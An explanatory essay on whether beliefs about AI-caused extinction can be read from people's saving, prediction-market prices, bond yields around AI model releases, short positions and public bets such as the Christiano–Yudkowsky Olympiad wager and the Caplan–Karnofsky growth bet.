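Most people who fear AI have never been offered such a bet, but nearly all of them could change how much they save and borrow. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, and that pessimists obviously would if they took their view seriously. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that his beliefs had no effect on how he lived.

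A common reply is that savings matter only in the futures where one survives, so a sensible person plans for those. This is right as far as it goes, but a lower chance of survival still makes saving less worthwhile. Suppose someone divides a fixed sum between the years before a possible catastrophe and an equally important period after it, and values spending in each by its logarithm. The share to save, *s*, is the one that maximises

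ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln *s*,

and the solution is *s* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). A similar calculation applies to someone who has no savings, earns the same income in both periods and can borrow without interest. That person should borrow a share *p*/(2 − *p*) of the later income.

| Probability of doom | Share of a fixed sum to save | Share of later income to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
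| 10% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 82% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% |

The model is crude, and real lenders charge interest and ask for security, but it shows that whether saving suggests insincerity depends on the probability the saver states. An observer couldn't detect a sincere belief in a 10% risk from someone's pension, since the saver should put aside 47% instead of 50%. At 99%, the professor should have almost stopped saving. Colbourn had an answer to Bloom's question. He put the chance of humanity lasting more than five years at about half, and said he planned to hold about half of his investments for longer than that.

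Timing makes borrowing less attractive than the table suggests. A person may be 90% sure that AI will eventually kill everyone, but only 20% sure that it will happen by 2030. If she borrows all she can, with repayment due in 2030, and the catastrophe comes in 2032, she spends her last two years bankrupt. She also fears some outcomes short of extinction, and savings might be useful in those.

Campaigners may also keep an ordinary financial life in order to be heard, because someone who tells a minister or a donor that he has emptied his pension in expectation of the end of civilisation won't seem a reliable judge of risk. Many people save by default, because their friends and relatives do. Even people who learn that they have a fatal illness, and presumably believe the diagnosis, reportedly change their saving and their non-medical spending only moderately.

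One of the better replies comes from Caplan, who argued against Noah Smith that nobody can infer a stranger's opinions from his investments. If that is true of opinions on economic policy, it should be true of opinions on AI. People overlook their own deaths when planning pensions, even though they all expect to die, which weakens the objection Caplan could make that extinction is too important to overlook.

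Cowen has also challenged worried people to explain why they don't act on their beliefs in financial markets. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* mentions two common answers. Some say they did act, by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and became rich. Others say nobody can trade on such an unprecedented event. Buying Nvidia shares shows that the buyer expected AI to become important, but plenty of optimists expected that too.

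Worried people's careers and donations are probably better evidence of their beliefs than their pensions. Someone who thinks that humanity has a fair chance of dying out, and that effort might prevent it, has more reason to spend borrowed money on that effort than on a long holiday. Many of the best-known pessimists do spend their working lives trying to reduce the danger. But this evidence is limited too, because people also work on unlikely disasters when the harm would be great enough. Grilo had sent 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, and he put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

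### Extinction markets

Traders on Manifold, a play-money site where users can create their own markets, have bet on human extinction for years, even though nobody could collect winnings after it happened. In September 2024, the site listed two markets on the same question at different prices, according to the related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. A market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 was priced at 7%. Another, on whether this would happen by 2030, was priced at 12%, but it was due to resolve "N/A" in 2027, which cancels all trades and returns the play money.

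The rules may explain the difference. In the first market, people who bet on survival profit if they are right, while those who bet on extinction can never collect. The only financial pressure on the price is therefore downward. In the second, neither side can win anything, so traders can express an opinion for free. We would expect a higher price there, but we can't establish the cause by comparing two markets with different traders.

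The first price was as high as 7%, even though nobody can profit by holding a bet on extinction to the end. Some buyers may have hoped to sell later to a more frightened trader, and others may just have wanted to record their view. Someone who bet on survival at 93 cents would have earned about 1.4% a year until 2030. The forum user Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, says that traders can find better returns elsewhere and that prices in these markets behave more like opinion polls. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play currency. People with more mana have more influence on the result, and nobody will ever score a correct prediction of extinction.

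The prices have also been inconsistent with one another. A commenter on a Manifold market about extinction from any cause before 2030 noted that its price was lower than that of the market about extinction by AI alone, even though AI is one of the possible causes. The commenter attributed this to people finding a vivid story more likely than a general statement that includes it. In a market with good returns, traders would quickly correct such an inconsistency.

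Lowering the death toll lets some of the winners collect, but it changes what the price measures. In March 2025, a small Manifold market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, stood at 5%. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky wrote that in most futures where this happens, AI kills everyone. Anyone buying for profit should therefore count only the remaining cases, in which AI kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves Manifold working. A trader who thought extinction 30% likely and a partial catastrophe 1% likely would expect to profit by selling at 5%.

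The problem is worse in markets that take longer to resolve. In June 2026, Manifold traders put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, in a market with 814 participants. Someone who thinks that figure is much too high can bet on survival at 86 cents and earn about 0.2% a year until 2100 if humanity survives.

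## Interest rates as a wager on AI growth or extinction

The best-known private bets on extinction were for between $100 and €10,000. At the start of 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds, and some economists think those bonds' prices also reflect a forecast about AI. Anyone who lends to a government for 30 years is betting, among other things, that people will be alive to spend the repayment and won't be so rich that they hardly need it.

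Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a blog post in January 2023 and later turned it into an academic paper. They define "transformative AI" as technology that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it to make them far richer have little reason to save, because a dollar matters more to them now than it will later. People who expect it to kill them will have no use for savings. Both groups save less and borrow more, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

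### Impatience, extinction and growth

The formula behind the argument is a standard one in economics. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the expected yearly growth in what people consume. The constant *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

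Someone who lends a dollar for a year needs enough interest to make up for three things. She is impatient, so she values next year's money *ρ* less. There is a chance *δ* that nobody will be alive to repay her or to spend the money. And if she expects to be richer by *g*, each dollar will matter to her about *σg* less.

If *σ* is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 4%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and his co-authors use as their benchmark for AI that goes well, would instead raise it to 31%. In the data they examined, real rates never went above 5%.

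In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to check that growth and interest rates are related in practice. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. The oldest data, from Britain, start in 1985, so they don't cover two separate 20-year periods. The researchers therefore also calculated real rates in 89 countries from ordinary bonds and professional forecasts of inflation, and found similar results.

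Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) attributes the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. It reports that the June 2026 version of Chow's paper still finds higher real rates where people expect more growth. Klein, who writes an economics newsletter, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s.

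None of this evidence involves growth anywhere near 30%, and the evidence on extinction is much thinner. The best evidence Chow and colleagues found concerns individual deaths. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But the Huntington's carriers learned of their risk from a test, whereas most investors have only heard arguments about AI.

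### What low rates rule out

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so lenders agreed to get back about 30 pence of purchasing power for every pound they lent. Those lenders are unlikely to have expected either explosive growth or extinction, though some may have bought the bonds because regulations or pension promises required it.

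Chow and his co-authors calculated how much various beliefs about AI should raise the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises economic growth from 1.8% to 30%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
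| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |

They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and thought it fairly unlikely even within 30 to 50 years. Either the markets were right, or anyone who knew better could make a lot of money. They leaned toward the first, because investors have strong reasons to correct a mistake of this size.

The conclusion is convincing for the first two rows of the table but not the last two. The same model predicts a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the effect the model predicts from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Real rates had also risen by two percentage points during 2022, which the researchers attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

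The bond market is even less informative about extinction alone. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is a risk of about 0.35% a year, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the real rate. A 1% chance adds 0.03 points. Nobody could detect a difference that small in a rate that can move two points in a year. Interest rates can be evidence against near-certain extinction within a decade, but they don't help much in choosing between 1% and 10%.

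Even a large rise in interest rates wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction. When Chow and his co-authors raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the rate their model predicted rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The model measures the chance that an extra dollar will be worth little or nothing to its owner, which would be true after a few decades of 30% growth or after extinction.

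Low rates are also compatible with a belief that very capable AI will arrive soon but have only modest effects on the economy. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. If investors are similar, a low rate may reflect how useful they think AI will be and give little evidence of when they expect it.

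Real rates have risen since that blog post. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the asset manager PIMCO, puts the rise since January 2023 at about one percentage point, based on the real rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead. This rise may not be a belated response to AI. As recently as March 2026, Halperin was discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Studies of individual days also suggest that news about AI has pushed rates down.

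### Yields when new models come out

So many things affect interest rates that it is hard to learn much about AI from their level. Andrews and Farboodi instead studied how rates moved around dates when investors learned something new about AI. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT. They tracked government bond yields (the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

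Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had already tried some of the models. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern as ordinary ones.

To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. They also adjusted for the number of bonds they tested. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, but with the 30-day window this rose to 13%. Another test, which makes weaker assumptions about when laboratories release models, gave 8% and 15%.

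The evidence is stronger when the releases are divided by how forecasts moved around them. Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will build a general AI system that can pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and control a robot. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. Random dates would produce a result as extreme as the one for those 17 less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% of the time with the longer one.

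Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, although we would expect them to if bad news about AI had the opposite effect of good news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't actually bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around these releases and 1.3 points around the others.

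This result calls for caution, partly because the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but the period had only about 800, so a typical day belongs to more than two windows. To separate the effects statistically, the researchers assume that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The result holds when any one release is removed, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain combinations of two or three releases makes it statistically insignificant, although yields still fall.

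Other researchers have found falls using narrower windows. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed.

| Study | Releases | Window around each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 dates | 61 trading days | Yields fell by over 10 basis points per release at some maturities |
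| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 dates | 3 days | Natural rate fell by 23 to 35 basis points in total |
| PIMCO | 43 days | Release day | Real rate five years ahead fell by about 100 basis points in total |

The studies use many of the same releases, so they are not independent confirmations. Their estimates of the size of the effect also differ. Christensen and Rudebusch's total works out to about one basis point per release, which would be easy to miss among ordinary movements over a few days.

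Researchers trying to explain why estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020 found that news about AI had lowered it. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. Much of the rise also came before investors were paying close attention to AI. The researchers call it a puzzle. If specialists can't explain a one-point rise, we can't infer a small probability of extinction from the level of rates.

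### Converting the falls into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, similar to the formula above, to translate the fall in yields into beliefs. For the average release, the fall could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. Alternatively, they may have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points. The second figure is half the first because the model sets *σ* at 2, so a one-point change in expected growth affects yields twice as much as a one-point change in the probability.

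The falls, multiplied by 30 releases, come to 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability or 1.47 points of growth. The first figure is hard to believe. Unless other news kept raising the probability between releases, it must have started at 2.93% a year or higher, which adds up to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. Investors in November 2022 would then have thought it more likely than not that money would stop mattering within 30 years, even though the 30-year real rate was below 2%. Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

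The paper tests whether reduced fear of extinction could fully explain the rise in bond prices. If investors became less worried about extinction and changed no other beliefs, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day should gain value in the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. Long-term ordinary bonds gained more, so something else must have contributed, and lower expected inflation is the obvious candidate.

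The same research has led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" and then reproduced the abstract of the paper's 2025 version, which interpreted the falls in bond yields as lower expected growth or less chance of an extreme outcome. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves bonds with no direct connection to AI. Both readings are defensible. A reaction shows that investors think AI matters, but we can't tell whether they expect riches, stagnation or death without knowing which economic model is right.

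### Why good news might lower rates

Interest rates could fall even if AI speeds up growth. Suppose one household owns shares in AI companies, while another lives on wages and keeps its savings in government bonds. A new AI system makes the first household richer and the second afraid for its job. The second household then puts more savings into bonds, and yields fall unless the shareholders borrow enough to offset this. In an economic model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

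Chow and his co-authors had anticipated the objection about inequality. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect the average investor weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca's model weakens the first argument, because the people who set the price of safe bonds may not own the shares.

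Theory doesn't settle whether expecting AI raises or lowers interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) had earlier found that AI could raise rates well before it arrives. Households in that model compete to build up wealth beforehand because their share of the future AI workforce depends on how wealthy they are when AI appears. Rates in the model reach as much as 16%. Blockworks reports that Maresca now regards the two papers as the extremes of what is theoretically possible.

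Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more explanations for the falls. Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save a larger share of what they have. Their extra savings push interest rates down, even if everyone expects to be better off. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay, so lenders accept a lower rate. The evidence for their explanation is weak so far, because the price of insurance against a US default did not move consistently around the releases, as it should have if investors had become less worried about the debt.

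Uncertainty can also hide a large change in expectations. By the simple formula with *σ* at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% should add five percentage points to the real rate. Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer investors' expectations from technology firms' spending on AI and arrive at growth of about 7%. But in their model the growth is so risky that people save as a precaution, and the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

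The risk of catastrophe can also lead people to save as a precaution. Extinction would make savings useless, but a disaster with survivors would make them more valuable, so economists generally expect the risk of such a disaster to lower interest rates. Fearing both may leave the amount an investor wants to save about unchanged.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out, in response to Chow and his co-authors, that interest rates also depend on the kind of growth. If AI only makes existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar will matter less in 2045 than it does now. If it also creates new things that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, they have a reason to save.

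It is equally plausible that rates will rise because of investment in AI. Goldman Sachs expects firms to spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years, and a Reuters columnist describes a growing consensus that so much investment will push up the natural rate of interest. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate slightly because of higher productivity. But the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. If rates rose because of the cost of building data centres, that would be evidence that firms are borrowing, but not that their lenders expect extinction or even a good return.

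Building on Andrews and Farboodi's first version, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. The laboratories in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek in those years, released "open-weight" models that anyone could download and run.

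If yields depended only on how fast AI was advancing, it shouldn't matter who controls the model. The contrast between open and closed models fits the explanations based on inequality better. A closed model suggests that a few firms will collect the profits, while an open one suggests cheaper AI for everybody and more widely shared growth. This is a guess, however, and open releases may differ from closed ones in other ways, such as how much they surprised investors. Still, the contrast makes it harder to explain the falls as relief about extinction. Many people who worry about AI consider open models more dangerous because nobody can recall them, but if investors share that worry, their fear and their hopes for growth would both raise yields after an open release.

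### Who would correct the market?

Chow and his co-authors support their trust in markets with examples. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals had barely moved. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, which the government had not disclosed.

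In that case, somebody could know the answer and be paid for knowing it, but a market that underrates extinction offers no such reward. Suppose investors think the risk is zero when it is 1% a year, and so lend at 3% when they should demand 4%. If humanity survives, borrowers repay the loans in full and the investors seem to have been right. Ordinary markets improve partly because people who make mistakes lose money and influence, but people who ignore extinction lose neither unless it happens.

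A trader who sees the mistake can still profit if other investors notice it in time. The usual method is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later at a lower price. When interest rates rise by one point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration in years, a measure of how long the holder waits to be paid. A fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three points. Chow and his co-authors estimate that such a rise in long-term rates would be worth at least $1 trillion to people betting against American government bonds.

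They acknowledge that the trade fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before the market has reacted. They think anyone who declines the trade for this reason must believe both that the catastrophe will be very sudden and that markets are bad at anticipating it. That requirement seems too strict, because someone who expects several years of visible AI progress and then a quick end could also decline if she thinks investors will interpret the progress as good news for profits.

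The benefit of borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Rates would rise if enough people did it, but that would take a great many people. If asset prices reflect an average weighted by wealth, and the owners of 1% of all wealth put the risk of extinction at 5% a year while everyone else puts it at zero, the real rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The worried minority could therefore be sincere, and even correct, without noticeably affecting the bond market.

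### Cowen's challenge to short the market

Tyler Cowen challenges people worried about AI extinction to act on their beliefs by asking whether they are short the market. He reasons that if they are right, most companies are worth far less than investors think, and people who know this ought to profit from it.

A common reply is that AI shares may rise sharply first. In a standard formula, a share's price is its yearly dividend divided by the return investors require minus the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, the price is $100. If investors start to fear a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they require 7% and the price drops to $80. If they also expect AI to raise dividend growth to 4%, the price is $133. Someone who shorted the share at $100 because she feared extinction would then lose about $33, even though investors had come to fear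 it too.

Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to what investors think about transformative AI because it could affect them in opposing ways. The risk of extinction lowers share prices, higher profits raise them, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of those profits. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement around model releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares.

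A pessimist could limit her losses by buying put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price. That answers the first reply, but not the second, that gains are worthless after everyone is dead. She needs share prices to collapse while she can still spend the money. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 30%, but thinks investors would panic early enough in only one in ten of those cases. Her chance of a useful profit from being right is then 3%, and in most of the remaining futures she loses what she paid for the options.

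Cowen's challenge is fairer to people who expect the danger to become obvious gradually. Someone who predicts a series of worsening accidents, after which governments shut down data centres, is predicting that AI shares will fall while she can still spend her winnings. If she has money to spare and won't bet on that fall at favourable odds, it is reasonable to ask how firmly she believes her prediction. The challenge has little force against someone who expects AI companies to make record profits until just before the catastrophe.

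Shorting bonds avoids part of the problem, since by the original argument the prospect of either AI-driven growth or extinction should raise interest rates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Real rates have risen since January 2023, so someone who made the same bet then because of AI has probably made money, depending on the bonds and the cost of borrowing them. But if Christensen and Rudebusch are right, news about AI was pushing rates down, so the profit is not evidence that the belief behind the bet was correct.

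## Bets on nearer events and payment for predicting other forecasters

Christiano's bet against bonds could pay off for reasons unrelated to AI. A bet on what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date is easier to interpret, and if the date is early enough, the winner can collect before any catastrophe. Forecasters can also earn money for answering questions about extinction if their pay depends on other forecasters' answers. Like prepaid bets, both methods avoid the problem that nobody could collect winnings after extinction.

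### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with very fast economic growth before AI could end the world. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt path whose details nobody could predict well. They settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems in two 4.5-hour sessions. About 8% of contestants win gold.

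*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave a chance of under 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that contest. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The winner would get "epistemic credit" rather than money, meaning that observers should give his opinions more weight.

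The two men never fully agreed on the terms. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI systems that required developers to release their system before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky thought this requirement foolish and said he stood by his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include a system built in the autumn, after that year's Olympiad. Christiano wrote in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would probably have gone up to 10% for a version that allowed attempts until December.

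In the same comment, he says he would concede if an AI built before 15 July 2025 solved enough problems in that year's Olympiad to win gold, with no partial credit and within the students' time limit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. They could mark the answers themselves if the marking looked defensible.

That July, Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score, based on marking by three former medallists. A year earlier, Google's systems had solved four problems, but they took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems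 into formal language.

These results appear to meet Christiano's terms, though outsiders couldn't check every condition. The Olympiad confirmed that Google's answers were correct but didn't examine how the system produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned that performance depends heavily on how much time and help a contestant gets. According to a commenter under Christiano's original post, the Manifold market resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition, so he was right to doubt that an AI would. Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for that problem, so the outcome didn't count for or against either of them.

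Small differences in wording can reverse the result of such a bet. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money market with about $1 million of trading, used the Grand Challenge and another AI mathematics prize to decide whether an AI had won. Some traders bought "yes" for a tenth of a cent. If they did so after July, the price was probably that low because nobody had won either prize. In that case, someone who had correctly predicted the medals could still have lost money.

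### How much one result should change an opinion

Suppose an observer trusted the two men equally before the contest. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the win moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour and raises his share of the observer's trust from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved to 92:84 in Christiano's favour, raising his share only to 52%.

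Christiano measured this in bits, or factors of two. Gold earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), which is one bit, while failure would have earned Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. These are the differences between their logarithmic scores. If Yudkowsky's figures were right, his expected gain from the bet was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

An observer needs 3.3 bits of evidence to move from even odds to 10:1, which takes about 67 independent bets of this kind on average. Christiano wrote that a larger set of bets would have been better.

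Even one bit may be too much credit. Christiano conceded in the comments that observers could reasonably change their minds very little, because neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad. He had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within days after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. His doubts were common at the time. The median date for gold in one series of public forecasts was 2043 in July 2021 and 2026 by July 2024.

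The result also depended on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything they had solved. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown a greater advance.

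The Olympiad tells an observer about extinction only if gold was more likely in futures that end in extinction than in futures that don't. In odds form, the calculation is

odds of doom after gold = odds of doom before × P(gold, given doom) / P(gold, given no doom).

If the last fraction is 1, the medal changes nothing, however much it surprised people.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to much more powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. If he put the chance of doom at 30% after a hard takeoff and 10% otherwise (these two figures are invented), his overall estimate of doom would rise from 16% to 20%. If he thought a gradual takeoff was just as dangerous, that estimate would not change.

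In 2023, Mikhail Samin bet that an AI was more than 70% likely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2027. After the results, he wrote that he was also more than 70% confident that AI would kill everyone. His success is some evidence that he judges the speed of AI progress well. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control the resulting AI, since an optimist about control could have made the same forecast. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a cash bet with Michael Vassar on nearly the same event. Vassar asked how winning such bets could lead people to change their minds, which the $500 payment doesn't ensure.

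Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a more relevant bet. Christiano says they looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, including the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10%. But Yudkowsky would win that bet only once the end of the world seemed too close to leave time for four such years, and Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out just before the end.

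Some readers took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's view makes no testable predictions about the next few years. His defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as people could foresee a Moon landing without knowing how rockets would develop over the next five years. That position is coherent, but it means he can't claim much support for his view of the outcome when he wins a bet about the steps.

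### Growth, collapse and protective laws

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet on world output with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its starting level. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

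If every dollar is worth the same to Karnofsky, he should take the bet when he puts his chance of winning above about 17%. But he may be much richer if output quadruples. If his income also quadruples and he values money by its logarithm, the $5,000 is worth only as much to him as $1,250 would be at his current income, and he should want a 44% chance. If he wins because the economy and his income have both halved, the money is worth twice as much to him and a 9% chance is enough.

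AI doesn't have to cause the change, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. Extinction would count as a collapse, but the payment is cancelled if either man dies before the bet is settled. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. It is ambiguous in the same way as a rise in interest rates, which could mean that investors expect to get rich or expect to die.

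Karnofsky and Caplan spent about a month on the wording. They defined "dramatic" in numbers and agreed to count goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. Even so, the result depends on whether Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold, so Karnofsky has let his opponent judge the bet. That can work between people who trust each other and are betting $1,000 against $5,000, but few strangers would accept that arrangement for a large sum.

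Another proposal is for people worried about AI to bet that governments will restrict it, for instance with a moratorium on new data centres. If such a law passes, they win money and expect to live to spend it. If it doesn't, they lose money they expected to have less time to spend.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaigner puts the chance of a moratorium at 10%. She thinks she has a 90% chance of living to use her money if it passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the law passes is worth buying at a price *π* when

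0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − *π*) > 0.9 × 0.4 × *π*,

which means any price below 20 cents. Someone who doesn't fear AI and also gives the law a 10% chance would gladly sell at 15 cents. They can trade even though they agree about the law, because they disagree about how useful money will be without it.

An observer who saw only her maximum price would conclude that she thinks the law is 20% likely. Someone who also knew her real estimate of 10% could work out that she thinks survival is 2.25 times as likely with the law as without it. They still couldn't tell how likely she thinks doom is, because survival chances of 9% with the law and 4% without it would lead to the same price as 90% and 40%.

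It is also unclear which way worried people should bet. If an excellent law removed the danger and AI then made everyone rich, extra money might matter little. A campaigner might have most use for the money if the law narrowly failed and she had to campaign for it again. A bet that the law would pass would also give her a financial interest in it, and give whoever sold her the contract a reason to lobby against it.

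### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasters who are paid for accuracy only if humanity survives earn the most by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe. With a quadratic payment, for example, a forecaster who reports a probability *q* of extinction gets 1 − *q*² if humanity survives and nothing otherwise, so the payment is highest when *q* is zero. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this with a company that asks its staff how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay them afterwards for accuracy. The staff can collect only if the company stays solvent, so they should say zero.

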